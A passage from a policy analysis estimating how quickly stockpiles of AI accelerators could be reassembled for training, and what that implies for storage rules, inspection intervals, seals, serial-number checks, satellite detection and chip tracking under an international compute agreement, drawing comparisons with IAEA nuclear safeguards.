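| Air-cooled hall, with liquid-to-air units in storage | 56 days | 14 days |
| 50 people for cabling instead of 250 | 112–152 days | 70–110 days |
| No network switches in storage | 224 days | 182 days |
| No CDUs | 252 days | 210 days |
| Air-cooled hall, with liquid-to-air units on order | 266 days | 224 days |

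#### Missing CDUs

The middle figure is based on a CDU delivery time of 30 weeks, roughly the middle of the range for chillers and cooling towers. Manufacturers' statements vary widely. Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech* quotes the chief executive of LiquidStack, a CDU maker, who said that demand was four to five times supply and that some competitors needed a year to deliver. Nautilus' *Speed Without Sacrifice* claims 12 to 16 weeks for the company's units and 12 to 18 months for the market as a whole. Both companies were advertising their speed, so they had a reason to exaggerate other makers' delays.

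*LiquidStack Lands 300-MW CDU Order* (Converge Digest, 2026) reports that a single American operator ordered two and a half times the cooling capacity that 1,000 racks need, so the quantity would not be unusual. Reassembly would take 101 days with Nautilus's shortest delivery time and the other low inputs, and 697 days with an 18-month delivery time and the other high inputs.

A party could begin with fewer than all 67 CDUs. Each 1.8-megawatt CDU can cool 15 racks, so ten could support 150 racks with 10,800 GPUs, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten hours. Missing CDUs therefore make it hard to use the whole stockpile, but they do little to prevent a party from exceeding a low limit on training.

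#### Missing network switches

Desmond reports that switches also contain memory and that their delivery times have risen with those of servers. A six-month wait for switches would affect all three stockpiles equally. If the switches and the CDUs were both missing, the total would still be 252 days, because the party could order both on the same day.

#### Too few skilled crews

With only 50 people, laying and connecting the cables would take 98 to 138 days instead of 20 to 28. Untrained workers could carry equipment and pull cable, but mistakes in labelling or connecting would make finishing take longer. McKinsey describes experienced engineers and field technicians as scarce, although a government could move them from other projects. A shortage of crews is also the only one in the table that the party can ease after work has started.

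#### A 10% failure rate after storage

The 10% rate is an assumption. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. A 10% rate is equivalent to two to five months of such failures appearing at once.

The number of affected machines depends on how many GPUs each contains. If each GPU independently has a 10% chance of failing, an eight-GPU server has a 43% chance of having no dead GPUs (0.9⁸), and a four-GPU tray has a 66% chance (0.9⁴). About 5,100 of the 9,000 servers, or 6,200 of the racks' 18,000 trays, would have at least one dead GPU. At three hours of work per machine, 100 technicians would need 15 days for the servers or 19 for the trays. Burn-in would add three days.

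Technicians can swap single modules between the servers' boards to recover all 64,800 working GPUs. In the racks, each circuit board holds two GPUs and a CPU, and both GPUs work on only 81% of the boards. Those boards would fill 810 racks with 58,320 GPUs. The other 6,480 working GPUs would each share a board with a failed one, so they could still do other work, but not in a complete rack.

If the faults were concentrated, perhaps because water had reached one corner of the warehouse, they would affect fewer machines. The party could then set those machines aside and start almost on time. Losing 10% of the GPUs lengthens a training run by about 11%, so a party in a hurry would probably accept the loss and repair the faulty ones later.

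#### A hall built only for air cooling

This restriction does not affect air-cooled servers, and a party with loose modules can avoid it by choosing air-cooled host servers. A party with NVL72 racks would need liquid-to-air units. Supermicro offers a 200-kilowatt model that could serve only one rack, so the party would need 1,000 of them. It would need 500 if it used 240-kilowatt models, which can each serve two racks.

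If these units were stored with the racks, placing them and bringing enough electricity to each rack might add two weeks. If they had to come from a factory, with the same 30-week wait as other CDUs, the racks would take 266 days to return to use, while the servers would still take 57.

If the party has no hall, most of these changes don't affect the middle estimate, because the CDUs, switches and liquid-to-air units would all arrive during the 12 months of site work. A shortage of crews or a high failure rate would still add time at the end, unless the party tested the hardware during construction.

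### The same estimate for 5,000 GPUs

A stock of 5,000 GPUs equals 625 eight-GPU servers or 70 NVL72 racks and needs 8 to 9 megawatts of power. The racks also need five 1.8-megawatt coolant distribution units. Ten crews could install the servers in three days at the measured speed, and four crews could place the racks in about the same time. If the cables are not in place, 40 people would need about ten days to lay them.

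The other inputs are mostly assumptions. Installation takes 3 to 5 days in the low case, 10 to 12 in the middle case and 20 to 22 in the high case. Finishing takes 5, 10 and 30 days in the same three cases. Burn-in is no shorter than for 72,000 GPUs, but there are fewer machines to debug in the trial runs. For loose modules, the middle case assumes the party can obtain the smaller number of parts in 45 days, which was the upper end of the normal wait before the shortage. The high case uses the documented wait of six months.

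If the party has no hall, it could use an existing factory. The low figure, 62 days, is the documented time from the start of work at Colossus to the arrival of the first rack. The middle and high figures, nine and 13 months, apply if the party orders its cooling and switchgear after the decision.

| Storage form | Hall | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose modules | Ready | 10 days | 67 days | 234 days |
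| 625 servers | Ready | 8 days | 20 days | 50 days |
| 70 NVL72 racks | Ready | 9 days | 20 days | 50 days |
| Any of the three | None | About 70 days | 290 days | 445 days |

The stockpile of 72,000 GPUs is about a fourteenth the size of the larger one, but in a ready hall the middle estimate for racks falls only by about half, from 42 days to 20. This is because a small party usually has fewer workers, and the fixed waits are the same for both stockpiles.

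A construction project's size also appears to have little effect on how long it takes. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) compared 138 American projects and found that large sites were often built at least as fast as small ones. Standard modular designs helped, as did bringing more of the supply chain in-house to shorten waits for equipment. Meta achieved the fastest project in the data by housing GPUs in large tents before the permanent walls were ready, although its projects as a whole took longer than average. These results cover only projects due to open in 2025, so they exclude plans that stalled before construction.

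The smaller stockpile's main advantage is that it can run on an existing electricity supply. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus* puts the former appliance factory's initial supply at 15 megawatts. That would power all 70 racks, but only about an eighth of the 1,000. Not needing a new substation cuts the high estimate from nearly three years to about 15 months.

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, 5,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a day and 10²⁷ operations in about two and a half years. With 72,000 GPUs, 10²⁴ operations would take less than two hours, and 10²⁷ would take 65 days.

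## What reassembly times mean for storage rules and inspections

Nuclear inspectors already use an equivalent of reassembly time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, estimates a "conversion time" for each form of material, meaning how long a state would need to turn it into the finished metal parts of a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* gives four ranges for this time.

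| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Compounds of these, unused mixed fuel, or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months |

The IAEA uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. It also sets a "significant quantity", the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms.

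The conversion times are short because the IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute material, and has built and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. The times also exclude transport and final assembly.

An equally well-prepared owner of accelerators would have a ready hall, trained crews and every missing part stored in another warehouse. The low estimates for 72,000 GPUs are based on these conditions and range from 16 to 21 days, so the storage form changes the time by less than a week. By contrast, on the same kind of assumptions, low-enriched uranium takes roughly ten or more times as long to convert as metal.

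### Where the comparison fails

A few hundred people with ordinary tools can assemble boards into servers, whereas uranium is hard to enrich without specialised plants. At one to two hours per server, 200 people working ten-hour days would need five to nine days to fit 9,000 boards into their hosts. They could do this in any dry building, so an inspector's finding that boards were stored loose might be out of date within a month.

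Suitable buildings are also common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, many of which could hold several thousand accelerators if their owners removed other machines. Halls of 130 megawatts, enough for all 72,000 GPUs, are much rarer. An inspectorate could plausibly list every hall of that size in a country, but for a smaller stockpile it should assume that a suitable hall exists.

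*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out two more differences. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but computation leaves no physical trace on a chip. There is also no mature method for predicting what a given amount of training will produce, so it is hard to base an inspection schedule on breakout time. A numerical limit on training removes part of the second difficulty, but the limit may have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so after two years the same result would take a ninth of the computing power.

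Even the nuclear quantities are disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill, and notes that lowering the official quantities substantially could change the conversion times. An agreement on accelerators would have to revise its equivalent figure far more often.

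### How often to visit a declared store

Suppose inspectors visit a store every V days and always notice if accelerators have gone. In the worst case, the owner starts to remove them just after a visit, and V days pass before anyone knows. If other countries then need A days to confirm the violation and act before the run reaches the limit, the longest safe interval is

V = R + T − A,

where R is the reassembly time and T is the training time. The table assumes that a response takes 14 days, which is only an illustration. It uses the low estimates of reassembly time, except that the fourth row includes the middle estimate of a six-month wait for parts.

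| Declared store of 72,000 GPUs | Reassembly time | Longest interval, limit of 10²⁴ | Longest interval, limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, ready hall | 16 days | 2 days | 67 days |
| NVL72 racks, ready hall | 17 days | 3 days | 68 days |
| Loose modules, ready hall, parts possibly elsewhere | 21 days | 7 days | 72 days |
| Loose modules, ready hall, no boards or server parts | 203 days | 189 days | 254 days |
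| Any form, no hall | 184 days | 170 days | 235 days |

Inspectors can wait months longer between inspections if they know that the boards or the hall do not exist, but only a few days longer if they know just the storage form. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a new register every 90 days, which is too infrequent for any case where a hall is ready and the parts might exist. It also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves accelerators. That is nearly as long as the shortest reassembly time, but a party that meant to break the agreement would not give notice.

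Part of a stockpile is harder to protect. The low estimate for returning 5,000 GPUs stored in servers to use was eight days, and the run to 10²⁴ operations would take about one more. A 14-day response would come too late even if the alarm were raised on the first day. With a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, no inspection schedule is enough unless other countries can act faster or a storage rule adds substantial delay.

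### Rules that keep parts away from the accelerators

Such a rule adds much more delay if the inspectorate holds the parts than if the owner does. The next table covers the case of 72,000 GPUs and a hall that is ready for them. Crews can do much of the work listed in the middle column while other crews lay cables, so the actual delay from that work may be close to zero.

| Rule | Extra work if the owner has the parts | Delay if the owner must replace them |
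|---|---|---|
| Boards apart from host servers | 5–9 days | About 6 months |
| Racks drained | Up to 10 days | Little more, since coolant is widely available |
| Racks without switch trays | 4–8 days | Unknown |
| CDUs held elsewhere | 1–3 weeks | About 7 months |

If a rule required owners to store boards apart from their host servers, rebuilding the servers would take an honest owner 9,000 to 18,000 hours of work. The owner would also have to take the servers apart and risk damage. Inspectors could check the boards' serial numbers and look for empty cases. But many companies make host servers, so a party could buy a second set, and inspectors would also have to watch sales of the cases and motherboards that fit the boards. The rule has no close equivalent for the NVL72, because its GPUs share a circuit board with their CPUs.

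Requiring owners to drain their racks adds almost no burden, since a careful owner would do it anyway before long storage. An inspector can check compliance in seconds by reading the nitrogen gauge. However, crews can refill the racks while others are still cabling the hall, so the rule adds little delay and is hardly worth negotiating for that purpose.

An agreement could also require owners to store NVL72 racks without their four cable cartridges. An inspector can see from behind the rack whether they have been removed. Refitting them would be a burden for an honest owner, because technicians have to repeat the whole start-up procedure, which takes from nine hours to several days per rack, and because the cartridges caused many of the early faults.

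Removing the nine switch trays instead would disable the same connections with less risk. At five to ten minutes per tray, 20 people could reinstall all 9,000 trays in four to eight days. A party would also struggle to replace the trays secretly, since their chips come only from Nvidia. Neither method would do much to enforce a low limit on training compute. If the compute trays trained at a quarter of normal efficiency over the ordinary network, 72,000 GPUs could still complete a run of 10²⁴ operations within eight hours. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 260 days instead of 65.

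Holding the CDUs elsewhere affects only liquid-cooled hardware without a built-in CDU. It also prevents an honest owner from using the hall for permitted liquid-cooled machines, which could cost the owner more than any other rule here. Inspectors can easily count 67 large units, but they would also need sales records, because several manufacturers could supply replacements and a party needs only a few to exceed a low limit.

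The draft treaty's definition of AI hardware includes cooling, power and network equipment, but its register lists only the chips and their interconnects. Adding coolant distribution units, spare switches and host servers to the register would create some paperwork for owners, but it would let inspectors judge which reassembly delays would actually occur.

### Counting ready halls

Counting ready halls adds no delay, but it affects the estimate more than any of the storage rules does. In the middle case, returning 1,000 NVL72 racks to use takes 42 days with a ready hall and 407 days without one.

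An IAEA procedure would carry over well to data halls. A state must give the agency preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build, and more detail during design and construction. Inspectors then compare the building with the declared design. For a data hall, the declaration would need to include the electricity supply, the air-cooling and liquid-cooling capacity, and the date when the hall could accept machines.

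This would take an owner little labour, but it could reveal commercial plans or the location of sensitive government computers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Secrecy therefore need not prevent an agreement, but governments would accept similar openness only if AI seemed as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

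The list should cover every hall with enough power and cooling, whatever is in it, because an operator can empty a working hall.

### Seals, cameras and serial numbers

A seal shortens the time before others find out about reassembly, so more of the reassembly time serves as warning, but it doesn't slow the reassembly itself. If cameras or electronic seals report a broken seal immediately, the inspectorate no longer has to visit every two or three days. However, the IAEA cannot send data remotely out of every country, and an agreement would have to settle this in advance. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

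Monitoring stored racks would be a modest task compared with the IAEA's existing work. Scher and colleagues cite more than 1,400 IAEA surveillance cameras, and Baker reports that the agency carried out about 2,900 inspections and verified 25,000 seals a year. Putting one seal on each of 1,000 racks would add 4% to the number of seals. Owners would have to let inspectors attend whenever staff opened a rack, for example to add nitrogen or replace a battery, so it may be cheaper to seal the room instead and film maintenance.

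Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. In the method Baker describes, they pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask the owner to produce those chips. The number of checks needed is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M / N),

where p is the desired chance of finding a violation, M is the number of missing chips and N is the number on the register. With 72,000 GPUs on the register, 32 checks give a 90% chance of discovering that 5,000 are missing. Discovering that 400 are missing takes 414 checks. Four hundred Blackwell GPUs are equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

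These checks are easy with loose modules, since an inspector can read the number on each one. Complete racks are easy to count but harder to look inside, and a closed rack could be missing several trays. Baker also suggests a minimum period between a chip's arrival and its departure, so that an owner cannot explain every missing chip as a recent shipment.

Inspectors must also make sure that a storage site is not a working data centre. For a warehouse, the electricity supply is probably the simplest thing to check. A building with only enough power for lights and a little heating cannot run even one NVL72 rack.

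### Inferences about hidden stores

Inspectors can apply these rules only to stores they know about. The IAEA's record shows that finding undeclared sites is a different problem from inspecting declared ones. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA also investigated undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three countries it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

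The same sources would probably matter most for accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from checking declared ones. It describes whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as the methods that need the least preparation, though the results depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Reassembly increases the number of people who know. In the middle estimate for 1,000 racks, 250 people lay cables, and loose modules require about 200 more to build servers.

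An assessor who suspects a hidden store usually cannot see what form the accelerators are stored in. The assessor can reasonably assume eight-GPU servers, because most older accelerators are in them and smugglers reportedly prefer them. The assessor should also use the estimate for a ready hall unless there is evidence that no such hall exists. Large purchases of network switches, host servers or CDUs that match no declared project would suggest that a party is removing the longest delays in advance.

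### What reassembly looks like from outside

The best way to tell a data centre from other buildings in satellite images is by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square metres and typically has a row of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

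The chillers of a one-megawatt site look like those of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a shipping container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four below that size. They stress that the 10-megawatt figure is based on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tries to hide its sites might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

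The full stockpile of 72,000 GPUs would draw about 13 times as much power as a 10-megawatt site, so it should be easy to find. The stockpile of 5,000 would draw 8 to 9 megawatts, just under the level below which detection becomes unreliable. Newer accelerators do more work with the same power. Ten megawatts can run about 5,500 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to nearly 14,000 H100s, and Scher and Thiergart cite an efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times a year. Analysts will also have to look for dry coolers, since racks that accept warm water need fewer chillers.

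Finding the site does not always give much warning. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that satellite images are most useful while a facility is under construction or maintenance. The same is probably true on land. If a party has no hall, the building work could be visible for most of the 13 months before training starts. If the hall is ready, its cooling plant is already in place, and the new signs are deliveries, followed by heat and power use once crews start the machines. In the middle case, crews do this only in the last few weeks before training starts.

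### Training spread over many small sites

Everything so far assumes that the accelerators return to one large hall. Developers can also divide a training run among many sites that exchange data less often. Rahman (2026) modelled this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that runs above the limits in several laws and proposals are feasible on sites too small to require registration, although efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

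Reassembling the accelerators at many small sites would shorten the delay and make the work harder to detect. Small sites don't need a new substation or a very large network, smaller groups of accelerators take less time to reassemble, and crews can prepare many sites at once. Each site's cooling equipment and electricity bill would also look ordinary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically within a decade.

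Splitting a run across more sites makes it less efficient and therefore longer, which matters little at 10²⁴ operations but could add months at 10²⁷. It also involves more technicians, landlords and delivery workers, any of whom could report what they saw. Still, an inspectorate that relied mainly on finding large halls would run a high risk of missing such a run.

This is one reason Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips themselves. They count fewer than 20 factories necessary for making AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. If inspectors record each accelerator at the factory and follow it to a declared site, it matters much less whether a party would later use one hall or a hundred. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that hidden sites become harder to find as they shrink, but that there is no particular size at which tracking production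 stops working. Rahman also recommends chip tracking, along with whistleblowing, financial investigation and registration thresholds based on memory as well as speed.

Tracking works well for accelerators that have not yet been made, but it does not locate those that left the factory before it began. Perhaps a million H100-equivalents of these have no known owner. Sales records and inspections can reduce that number, but for the rest, assessors will still depend on informants, intelligence and an estimate of how quickly someone could return the hardware to use. The longer governments wait to start tracking, the more accelerators will leave the factory untracked.
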